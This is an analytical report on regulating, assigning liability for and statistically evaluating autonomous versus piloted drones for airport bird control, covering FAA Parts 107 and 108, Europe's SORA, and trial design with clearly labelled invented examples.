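Most commercial drone flights in the United States come under Part 107, the FAA's rules for drones weighing less than 55 pounds. Each flight has a remote pilot in command, who must hold an FAA certificate and has final authority. Someone without a certificate may work the controls only if the remote pilot is supervising and can take over immediately. The crew must keep the drone in sight, normally keep it below 400 feet, and give way to all other aircraft. A pilot may fly only one drone at a time and needs FAA permission to enter controlled airspace, which surrounds most busy airports.

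Part 107 allows an algorithm to steer a drone, provided the remote pilot can still direct it. The rule therefore currently permits supervised autonomy but not full autonomy. The FAA can waive the line-of-sight rule and the limit of one drone per pilot, but not the requirement that the pilot be able to direct the drone.

Chasing gulls off the grass fits these rules well, but herding may have to start several kilometres out, beyond the crew's sight. For that, an airport would need a waiver whether a pilot or an algorithm was steering.

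Airports also need permission to disturb birds with a drone. The FAA (2023) told airports in a letter that the Airborne Hunting Act generally prohibits harassing wildlife from any aircraft, including a drone. State and federal employees and their authorised agents are exempt when doing official work such as protecting human life. Others need a permit that specifically covers drones. Federal permits can allow people to "scare or herd" migratory birds, but eagles and endangered species may require a further permit. A company or person must hold the permit, even if software decides when to fly the drone at the birds.

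The letter also includes flying advice from the US Department of Agriculture, such as approaching songbirds low and vultures higher. One of the department's biologists had observed that multirotor drones are useful for herding geese during their moult, when the birds cannot fly. But the letter sets no minimum distance or maximum closing speed, so a crew could follow all the advice and still scatter flocks.

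### What Part 108 would change

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new set of rules, Part 108, for routine BVLOS flights at low altitude. They would replace what DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, calls a patchwork of waivers and exemptions. The main differences for the people in charge are these:

| | Part 107, in force | Part 108, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Within the crew's sight | Beyond the crew's sight |
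| Final authority | Remote pilot | Operations supervisor |
| Oversight of each flight | Remote pilot | Flight coordinator, where needed |
| FAA pilot certificate | Required | Not required |
| Drones per person | One | Several in some cases |

According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, the operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and for ensuring that staff are properly trained. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Pilot Institute, a training company, quotes the proposed description of the supervisor as "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the company's drones. Part 107 uses almost the same words for the remote pilot, who watches one drone, while the supervisor may not be watching any.

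In the preamble to its proposal, quoted in DroneXL (2025), the FAA argues that a pilot's certificate "is not consistent with the envisioned UAS", or unmanned aircraft systems. The pilot of a crewed aircraft keeps the flight safe from the flight deck, but the FAA expects increasing autonomy to continue changing that role. Testing people's steering skill makes little sense if the drone gives them no way to steer. This reasoning is based on how the FAA expects the drones to work, and it does not establish that software flies them more safely than people do.

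Measurements of takeover time partly support the FAA, because a person usually reacts too slowly to correct a drone's distance from oncoming birds. But drone companies and industry groups objected that the proposal would effectively rule out direct manual control, according to a later summary by DLA Piper (2025). Flight coordinators would instead give high-level commands through an automated system. The objectors argued that this would remove human intervention as a safety backup and ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots.

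For bird control, the proposal would suit motion primitives much better than teleoperation. A coordinator could tell the drone to circle the flock or return to base, but might not be able to steer it by hand if it started following the wrong birds.

DroneXL (2025) proposed keeping certified pilots for manual BVLOS flights and adding a rating for the extra skills, much as airline pilots add ratings for larger aircraft. It also noted that flight coordinators would need only five hours on the type of drone they supervise. That is about half the median experience of the pilots in the British accident reports. Those pilots were flying by hand, so the comparison is loose, but five hours gives coordinators very little time to see a drone behave unexpectedly.

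The operating company would decide most of the training. An opinion article, Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108*, says this resembles other corporate aviation but raises the concern that standards would vary between companies. They probably would. But the Part 107 exam doesn't test knowledge of geese, and a company that wrote its own course could teach bird behaviour, as Aerium did for its Robird crews.

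### Whether Part 108 would cover an airfield

The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) lists the uses that Part 108 is meant to allow: package delivery, agriculture, aerial surveying, civic interest, training, demonstration, recreation and flight testing. The list does not name airport bird control. "Civic interest" seems the closest fit, especially for a city-owned airport, but a private contractor might find it harder to qualify under that category. The FAA would need to settle whether bird control is covered, either in the final rule or in guidance.

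Railway Age's *FAA, TSA Eye ‘Beyond Visual Line of Sight’ Drone Operations Rule* quotes the FAA as saying that Part 108 drones also "could not interfere with operations and traffic patterns at airports". This does not necessarily rule out drones that chase birds. Pilots flew drones at birds beside the airport in Grand Forks while a very similar ban in Part 107 was in force. A drone can avoid interfering with traffic by working in gaps agreed with the control tower, but it would interfere if it followed a flock into the approach path.

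The proposal could still leave airports with no legal way to herd birds at long range. DLA Piper's October summary reports that companies could no longer get new BVLOS waivers under Part 107. If bird control did not qualify under Part 108 either, an airport could still chase birds with a drone that stayed within its pilot's sight, but could not send the drone farther to meet distant birds.

Right of way is also unsettled. Under the proposal, some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports or flying in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around larger airports. A bird drone would therefore have to give way to nearly every aircraft it met.

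Giving way requires knowing that the other aircraft is there. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wants BVLOS drones to be able to detect and avoid all aircraft, including those that broadcast nothing. Nijenhuis had the same worry about Robird and helicopters. Ryan reports that the US Government Accountability Office has found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

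The final rule is late, and any of these provisions could change because the FAA has not published its text. In January 2026, the FAA reopened public comments on right of way and on the equipment that makes aircraft electronically visible. On 10 July, it sent the final version to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal rules (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review the morning after Congress's 7 December deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

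The FAA plans further trials through BEYOND, a programme in which state, local and tribal governments help it work out how to integrate drones. It announced the second phase on 27 August, with up to eight new participants (AirPro News, *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration*, 2026). They will examine flights at airports and in controlled airspace, among other problems from the first phase (Daleo, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*, 2026). Bird control is not an announced theme, but the trials could still help, because a drone that clears gulls from a runway needs much the same arrangements with the tower as one that inspects it.

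### How Europe assesses the risk

European Union law sorts drone flights mainly by risk. Flying a drone at birds beside a runway would normally fall into the "specific" category, for which the operating company needs permission from the national aviation authority. Companies usually support their applications with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by an international group of aviation authorities.

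Under version 2.5, the company first works out a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. It then works out an air risk class, from a, where the drone is very unlikely to meet a crewed aircraft, to d, where a meeting is most likely. Together these give a level from I to VI, known as the SAIL, which determines how much evidence the company has to provide:

| Final ground risk class | Air risk a | Air risk b | Air risk c | Air risk d |
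|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or lower | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |

A quadrotor less than a metre across, flying slower than 25 metres a second over ground that the airport has closed to the public, is in ground risk class 1, the lowest. But an airport in controlled airspace starts in air risk class d, so the flight begins at level VI, the most demanding. If the company persuades the authority that flying only between take-offs and landings, as the Brussels drone did, lowers the air risk to class b, the level falls to II. Agreeing with the tower to fly only in those gaps would then change the level far more than replacing the pilot with an algorithm would.

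SORA deals with human error through several of its 17 safety objectives. The company has to show that its crew can coordinate, is fit for duty and can understand the controls. From level III upwards, the drone also needs automatic protection against pilot commands that would take it outside its safe flying limits, a requirement similar to run-time assurance. SORA gives the company no general credit for replacing the pilot with software. With more automation, the company would rely less on evidence about the crew and more on evidence about the drone's design.

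European law defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. The rooftop pigeon system in Switzerland had a supervisor, so it would not have met that definition.

Separate requirements cover containment, which means keeping the drone inside its approved volume of air. They are stricter where an escaped drone could do more harm. At the basic level, no single failure likely during the drone's life should let it escape. An earlier version of SORA set a stricter level of less than one escape per 10,000 flight hours. At the rate Robird flew at Edmonton, 10,000 hours would take well over a century, so the company would have to support such a figure with engineering analysis and tests of the boundary system rather than its flight record.

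SORA covers the danger a drone poses to people on the ground and to other aircraft. A drone that stayed within its operational volume could meet all of SORA's requirements even if it scattered every flock, so the airport needs a separate assessment of where frightened birds might go.

### Machine learning under European guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out separate guidance for machine learning in a 2024 concept paper. The paper distinguishes three levels of AI. At Level 1 the software assists a person, at Level 2 it works with a person as part of a team, and at Level 3 it makes decisions and acts with little or no human involvement. The guidance covers only the first two levels. A camera system that alerts staff to geese would be at Level 1. A learned system that detected the geese, launched the drone and chased them by itself would probably be at Level 3.

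The developer of a bird detector would first define the conditions in which it is supposed to work, such as species, distance, light and weather. The training and test data have to represent those conditions. The developer then has to estimate how well the software will perform on birds that were not in the training data, and check during use that conditions stay within the defined range. A detector trained on gulls at midday would need more data before an airport could rely on it for starlings at dusk. Under the guidance, the software should also give explanations that users can understand in the time they have, which may be almost none when a drone is close to a flock.

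These requirements would apply to a learned system that located the birds, but not to the Caltech algorithm's fixed formulas. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI that build on this work.

### South Korea's drones

South Korea has moved faster than most countries towards automated bird control. After the Muan crash, its transport ministry announced bird-control drones in April 2025 and commissioned AI-guided ones that August. Software would do most of the steering in the planned system.

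It is unclear how many of these drones, if any, now work regularly at airports, or who supervises them. The ministry's funding for 2025 and 2026 was for development rather than routine use. A drone that launches automatically would also be hard to trust while airport staff were still learning how often their new bird radar raised false alarms.

Korean law requires a responsible person even for an automated drone. Drone pilots must qualify, with stricter tests for heavier aircraft. Flights near airports need approval, and flights at night or beyond the pilot's sight also need special approval. Calling the system automatic does not settle who may authorise a launch or who must bring the drone back when the tower calls, so the ministry could reasonably require each airport to name that person before the first flight.

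### Who answers for a failure

A named pilot makes responsibility easy to trace. Investigators know whom to interview, and the regulator can fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate. The risk of losing that certificate also gives the pilot a personal reason to refuse an unsafe flight, even under pressure from a manager. In the Santa Monica collision, responsibility was easy to trace to the pilot, Akemann, who agreed to plead guilty.

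The pilot may also take the blame for something no pilot could have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, and in her account a human operator can protect a technological system by absorbing the blame for its failure.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path, and Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving. The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and oversight. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty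 to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez was partly to blame, because she had been looking at her phone and a fully attentive driver might have saved Herzberg. The supervisor of a herding drone could be in a worse position, because the birds may come too close before anyone has time to take over. Holding that supervisor responsible for the drone's spacing would be unfair and would not improve the software.

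The best argument for placing responsibility on the operating company, as Part 108 would, is that the company chooses the drone, its settings, the staff and their shifts. At Amazon, no pilot on duty could have restored the landing switches that the company had removed from its drones, or changed the hours at which crews scanned for cranes. A company can correct such problems across its whole fleet, and it can usually afford to compensate people injured by a failure.

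But the operating company might blame the radar supplier, which might blame the airport for installing the radar badly. Twenty months after the Muan crash, police had not referred anyone to prosecutors over its cause. That investigation was unusually complicated, but it shows how long it can take to establish who is to blame when several organisations share control.

Even if a pilot is named as responsible for the drone, in many legal systems the employer has to pay for harm that the pilot's negligence causes at work. Manufacturers can also be liable. A new EU directive treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that its maker was negligent. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries and damage to private property but not property used only for business, so an airline would have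 to claim for a damaged engine under other law.

An airport can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing beforehand who is responsible for each kind of failure, according to who could have prevented it:

| Failure | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The drone takes off with an airliner about to land | Whoever authorised the launch |
| The pilot ignores an instruction from the tower | The pilot |
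| The drone hits a crane that is missing from its map | Whoever was supposed to update the map |
| The software flies into a flock within a second | The manufacturer, or the company that chose the settings |
| The supervisor misses an alarm after a nine-hour shift | The supervisor and the company that set the shift |

Such an agreement does not bind a court or a regulator, but it gives each party a reason to fix the problems it controls. It also depends on good records, so the drone should log every command, its source (the pilot, the algorithm or a safety monitor) and what the supervisor's screen was showing at the time. Without a record of the screen, an investigator could easily mistake a warning that never appeared for one that the supervisor ignored.

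## How to measure the two fairly and choose between them

A log detailed enough to settle who was to blame for a failure would also supply most of the data for comparing a pilot with an algorithm. For each engagement, the airport needs six measures:

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Birds out of the zone | A failure if any of the flock is in the protected zone at the end, or returns within 30 minutes |
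| Flock broken up (herding only) | A failure if part of the flock leaves the rest and does not rejoin within a minute |
| Approach limit breached | A failure if the drone itself closes to less than the set distance |
| Drone outside its permitted area | A failure however brief the crossing |
| Late or failed abort | A failure if the drone is not clear within a set time of the order to break off |
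| Time to clear | Seconds from launch until the last bird leaves |

The limits of 30 minutes and one minute are examples, but the airport has to set its limits before the first flight. It also has to include failures in the time measure, recorded as "not cleared", because averaging only the successes would make a controller that gave up on difficult flocks look better than it is.

Missed aborts and needless aborts need separate counts. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a similar monitor in a self-driving car. If the records did not show which kind of mistake the monitor had made, a modest run of later successes seemed to restore confidence in it. When the analysis separated the two kinds, restoring confidence took about a thousand times as many successes in one case, and no number was enough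 in another. Someone other than the monitor also has to judge what the correct decision was. If a drone breaks off and nothing bad happens, a scorer still has to work out from the flight tracks whether it would have been safe to continue.

Counting failures per engagement avoids a distortion that comes from counting them per flight hour. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) suggests a rate per flight for airliner control systems, because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing. With a bird drone, the danger is likewise concentrated in the minutes it spends near the flock. If one drone patrols for an hour per engagement and another flies for five minutes, the first would look twelve times as safe per hour, even if both failed equally often per engagement.

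### Easy flights and hard flights

Tesla's published figures implied a 43 percent lower crash rate with Autopilot on than with only active safety features. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) found that drivers did 93 percent of their Autopilot miles on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles an hour, compared with 30 percent of their other miles. Such roads have fewer crashes per mile. After he controlled for freeway driving, Autopilot's advantage shrank to 10 percent.

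An airport could easily produce the same effect by sending the algorithm after gulls on the grass at midday and calling a pilot for moving flocks at dusk. In this invented example, each flies 200 engagements:

| | Easy engagements failed | Hard engagements failed | All engagements failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 2 of 40 (5%) | 48 of 160 (30%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Algorithm | 18 of 180 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 26 of 200 (13%) |

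The pilot is better at both kinds of engagement but has almost twice the algorithm's overall failure rate. If half of each one's engagements had been hard, the overall failure rate would have been 17.5 percent for the pilot and 25 percent for the algorithm.

The robotaxi company Waymo has gone further than most in correcting for such differences. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers. The benchmark accounts for which parts of each city the cars use. The human rate for crashes with any injury varies widely by location, with 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo also adjusts that rate for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police.

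Waymo still says that no perfect comparison exists, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts point out the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. A fair amount of error in the benchmark would not erase a gap of 95 percent, but it might erase the smaller differences likely between a trained pilot and a herding algorithm. Uneven reporting would be a problem at airports too, because software can log every breach of the approach limit, while a pilot without tracking equipment can report only the breaches they notice.

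### How many engagements a comparison needs

Suppose a drone completes n engagements without leaving its permitted area. If the true chance of leaving is p each time, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent, so

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in n operations use 3/n as the approximate upper 95% confidence limit on its rate. By the same rule, an airport needs about 3,000 engagements without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, which would take 15 seasons at 200 engagements a season. If one engagement fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700.

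By the same rule, Aerium's claim of more than 10,000 Robird flights without trouble is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 problems per 10,000 flights. That assumes someone was looking for trouble on every flight. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a count of zero.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three works badly for comparisons. If a pilot has flown 300 flights without a failure and an algorithm has flown 3,000, the upper bounds on their failure rates are 1 percent and 0.1 percent. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the number of flights.

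Comparing two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, takes a different formula. For a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5 percent chance of finding one where none exists, the number of engagements in each arm is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Failure rates to tell apart | Engagements per arm |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
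| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 |

A trial at one busy airport could therefore compare how often birds stay in the zone, but not how often drones cross a boundary. Comparing the pilot, the algorithm and shared control with each other would require a stricter test for each pair, which raises the sample size from 430 to about 580 per arm, or roughly 1,700 in all. That would take almost nine seasons at one airport, or less than one season at ten airports using the same protocol.

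These figures assume that engagements are independent, which is optimistic if the same gulls come back every morning. A long run of successes may only mean that conditions stayed easy. A standard correction for correlated results multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of engagements per flock and ρ is the correlation between their results. With five engagements per flock and a correlation of 0.2, 430 becomes about 770. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) developed a way to assess software when one failure may make the next more likely. In a related example, Salako and Muhammad found that assuming independence gave the most optimistic result of the models they compared.

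An airport short of pilots may accept an algorithm that is not much worse. If both have a true failure rate of 10 percent, a trial needs about 570 engagements for each to rule out a rate five percentage points higher for the algorithm. A small trial that finds "no significant difference" does not show that the algorithm is close enough, because the trial could have missed a large difference.

### What testing cannot reach

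The failures that matter most are too rare to count in testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. Running one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take an average of 114 years.

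Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* reached a similar conclusion about self-driving cars. The cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Estimating their death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which 96 deaths would occur at the human rate.

Some failure rates of bird-control drones are easy to measure, and others are nearly impossible. A 10 percent failure rate with flocks is simple to measure. Showing that a drone escapes less than once per 10,000 flight hours, the stricter limit in an earlier version of Europe's SORA method, would take 30,000 hours without an escape, or 360,000 five-minute flights. No airport could directly measure the chance of a drone hitting an airliner.

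Littlewood and Strigini show that a clean record is weak evidence of reliability by itself. An observer who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Strong confidence must therefore come partly from evidence gathered before the test, such as a proof that a simple monitor works.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how to combine the two cautiously. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the true failure rate is no higher than some target ε. The method then takes the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement. For a clean record, the number of trials needed for 95 percent confidence in a rate below p is approximately

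n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Suppose an airport wants to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 and the developers were aiming for 1 in 10,000. If the airport is already 90 percent confident that they met that target, it needs about 830 clean engagements. At 50 percent confidence it needs about 3,300, slightly more than without the method, and at 10 percent about 5,700.

The saving is valid only if the 90 percent figure is well justified. A verified boundary monitor could justify that much confidence in containment, whether a pilot or an algorithm is flying. Nothing comparable exists for flock behaviour, because a proof about software cannot establish what geese will do.

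Software updates weaken the evidence further. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a car has 69 million clean miles, just enough to support its makers' claim, and then receives new software. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that the new version is no worse, the car needs another 19 million clean miles. At 80 percent, it needs about 170 million, more than twice the original distance. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter and counts only tests of the same version. Similarly, an airport that loses half its pilots in a year cannot assume that the old crew's record applies to the new one.

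### Failing together

Average failure rates also leave out how the failures are grouped. Suppose that an airport has 20 engagements every day and that three ways of flying each fail 10 percent of the time over a year. The numbers are invented, and a bad day is one when at least half the engagements fail:

| | Failure rate on 19 days in 20 | Failure rate on the 20th day | Bad days |
|---|---|---|---|
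| Pilots who fail independently | 10% | 10% | One in about 380 years |
| Pilots who share some problems | 8.9% | 30% | About one a year |
| One program with a common flaw | 5.3% | 100% | About 18 a year |

The program does better than either group of pilots on most days, but its failures happen together, perhaps whenever fog interferes with its bird detector. A bad day is worse than the same number of failures spread over a month because the bird control staff have to deal with every flock at once. The pilots in the middle row are more realistic, since crews share weather, briefings and night shifts.

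A flaw that appeared on one day in 20 would soon be noticed and, with luck, fixed for every drone at once, whereas an airport has to retrain pilots individually. A rarer flaw might stay hidden through a whole trial, then ground the entire fleet or cause every drone to make the same error, much as Amazon's drones crashed in the same way within minutes of each other.

Installing a second program from another team would help less than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written versions were more reliable together than alone, but by much less than independent failures would imply. One reason is that the teams make similar mistakes. Another is that some situations are hard for any program, so the chance that both fail is

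P(both fail) = p² + V

where p is the average failure rate of each program and V is the variance in difficulty between situations. For example, if both programs never fail in 90 percent of situations and fail 10 percent of the time in the rest, each has an average rate of 1 percent. Independent programs would fail together once in 10,000 engagements, but these would do so once in 1,000.

The formula also applies to a pilot backing up an algorithm, if dusk or fog is difficult for both. Butler and Finelli say that experiments cannot establish independence at very low failure rates, because observing enough joint failures would take the same impossible amount of testing. An airport can still limit the damage by updating one drone at a time and keeping a crew that can work without drones.

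### A fair trial

A trial should compare a pilot steering by hand, an algorithm flying the whole engagement, and shared control through motion primitives. All three should use the same aircraft, sensors, approach limit and software boundary. Otherwise the trial might measure the effect of a better radar display, just as the Workum trials measured the effect of a better drone. Herding and dispersal need separate trials.

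Once staff agree that a flock qualifies, a computer should choose the pilot or the algorithm at random, so that nobody can save the easy flocks for a favourite. It should balance the assignments within each species and time of day. The trial could reasonably start with geese, gulls, starlings and one unfamiliar species. A resident flock may remember the morning's drone in the afternoon, so it is better to assign whole days to either the pilot or the algorithm for those birds and treat each day as one result.

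Each engagement must count for the controller that the computer chose, even if someone else finishes it. If a supervisor takes over from the algorithm, that counts as the algorithm failing to complete the job. The test must also record refusals, because a controller that declined every difficult flock would otherwise have an excellent record. US rules require someone who can direct the drone during every flight. That person should follow the same written rule for taking over from a pilot as from the algorithm, because a supervisor who distrusts the algorithm might otherwise interrupt it sooner.

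If only two pilots flew all 430 engagements, the results would be good evidence about those two but not about pilots in general. The trial needs perhaps ten pilots, including recent trainees, and none of them should have helped to build the drone. The software has to stay unchanged until the trial ends. If the developers must fix something dangerous, the new version's engagements should be counted from zero.

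Some faults are too rare to wait for, so the team should cause them deliberately, over closed ground with a virtual runway. It could freeze the radar feed, shift the reported positions of the birds by 3 metres, give a false altitude or cut the radio link. The pilots should know that faults will happen but not when. If a pilot or algorithm handled the same fault in sixty tests without failing, the upper bound on its failure rate for that fault would be about 5 percent.

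*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that finding a failure shows that it is possible but not how often it will happen. To estimate how often a drone will fail in ordinary operations, evaluators should multiply its failure rate in these tests by how often the tested situation occurs. If a drone mishandles 10 percent of lost links and loses its link once in 200 engagements, it will mishandle one about every 2,000 engagements. The test conditions should also match the airport's. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often do not follow the distribution of conditions in real use. For example, testing a hundred link failures in calm weather gives a poor estimate of how a drone will handle them at a windy coastal airport.

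The scorers should not know who or what was flying, so they can work from overhead video and anonymous tracks, with radio traffic removed. They might still recognise the algorithm's regular circles, so the team should ask them to guess the controller each time. If they are right much more than a third of the time, the blinding has failed, and measures that depend on judgement, such as whether a flock broke up, deserve less trust than those a computer can calculate. Follow-up counts over the next 24 hours would help catch flights that only seemed to work, as some may have with the gulls at Grand Forks.

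### A worked decision with invented numbers

Suppose an airport has run such a trial and has four options: hand flying without a software boundary, hand flying with one, an algorithm, and shared control. All numbers below are invented.

The airport first applies two pass-or-fail limits. Drones may leave their permitted area on fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, and may abort late or not at all on fewer than 1 in 100 orders to abort. Showing with 95 percent confidence that both limits are met takes about 3,000 runs at the boundary and 300 abort orders, all without a failure. Few of these runs need birds, so the airport could finish the boundary tests in a month at 100 runs a day.

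Hand flying without a software boundary produces four crossings in 3,000 runs, so the airport rejects it, even though these pilots moved the most birds. Success at moving birds doesn't make up for putting a drone in front of an airliner. The other three options produce no crossings and pass.

The next measure is expected harm. Aviation safety teams commonly use a matrix that sorts each hazard by severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and by likelihood, from extremely improbable to frequent. The airport rates a breach of the approach limit as negligible, a failure to move the flock properly as minor, and a mishandled fault or emergency as major. It classes a hazard as "frequent" if it happens more than 10 times in 1,000 engagements, and "occasional" if it happens 1 to 10 times.

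| Failures per 1,000 engagements | Severity | Pilot | Algorithm | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach limit breached | Negligible | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Birds still in the zone, or flock broken up | Minor | 100 | 120 | 90 |
| Fault or emergency mishandled | Major | 4 | 10 | 5 |

The matrix cannot distinguish between the three options because they all fall in the same cells. For each option, the first two kinds of failure are frequent and the last is occasional. A matrix is useful for spotting an unacceptable hazard, but its categories are too broad to rank options that are all tolerable.

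To rank them, the airport gives each level of severity ten times the weight of the one below: 1 for negligible, 10 for minor and 100 for major. The pilot's expected harm is then 100 × 1 + 100 × 10 + 4 × 100 = 1,500 points per 1,000 engagements. The three rows correspond to aggression, flock response and stress, and changing their weights changes the choice:

| Weights for aggression, flock response and stress | Pilot | Algorithm | Shared control | Lowest harm |
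|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 100 | 1,500 | 2,220 | 1,440 | Shared control |
| 1, 10, 200 | 1,900 | 3,220 | 1,940 | Pilot |
| 1, 2, 100 | 700 | 1,260 | 720 | Pilot |
| 50, 10, 100 | 6,400 | 3,200 | 3,400 | Algorithm |

With the other weights unchanged, the pilot becomes the best choice if the weight on stress rises above 160 or the weight on flock response falls below 4. Either change is plausible. The algorithm is the best choice only if the weight on aggression exceeds 40, which counts a close approach at least four times as much as a failure to move the flock. Such a high weight is hard to defend unless the birds are a protected species. It also risks counting the same harm twice, because a breach that scatters the flock is already counted in the second row.

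The airport should not include the upper bounds from its clean boundary tests in this sum. A bound of 1 in 1,000, multiplied by a catastrophic weight of 10,000, would add 10,000 points to every option and outweigh everything else, even though no drone crossed the boundary in those tests. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) similarly warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious upper bounds can backfire in later decisions.

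The narrow win for shared control is also uncertain. It depends partly on the estimates that the pilot mishandles 4 emergencies per 1,000 engagements and shared control mishandles 5. If the true figure for shared control were 6, the pilot would win. Telling 4 from 5 by waiting for emergencies would take about 70,000 engagements per arm. If 40 engagements in 1,000 involve a fault or emergency, the pilot mishandles 10 percent of them and shared control 12.5 percent, and planned faults could separate those rates with about 2,500 tests per arm. That is still a lot of work, but it is so much less than waiting that the trial should include planned faults. An airport that could not run that many tests would have to treat the two as tied and decide on cost or on the risk of bad days.

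Staffing could matter more than any of these differences. The comparison assumes that a crew answers every alert. When nobody is available, the birds mostly stay. At Workum, they left only 15 percent of undisturbed fields within five minutes. If we therefore assume that each unanswered alert has an 85 percent chance of counting as a failure to move the flock, the algorithm becomes the best choice under the original weights once crews miss more than about 11 percent of alerts. This holds only if the algorithm can answer every alert and the law allows it to fly without a supervisor.
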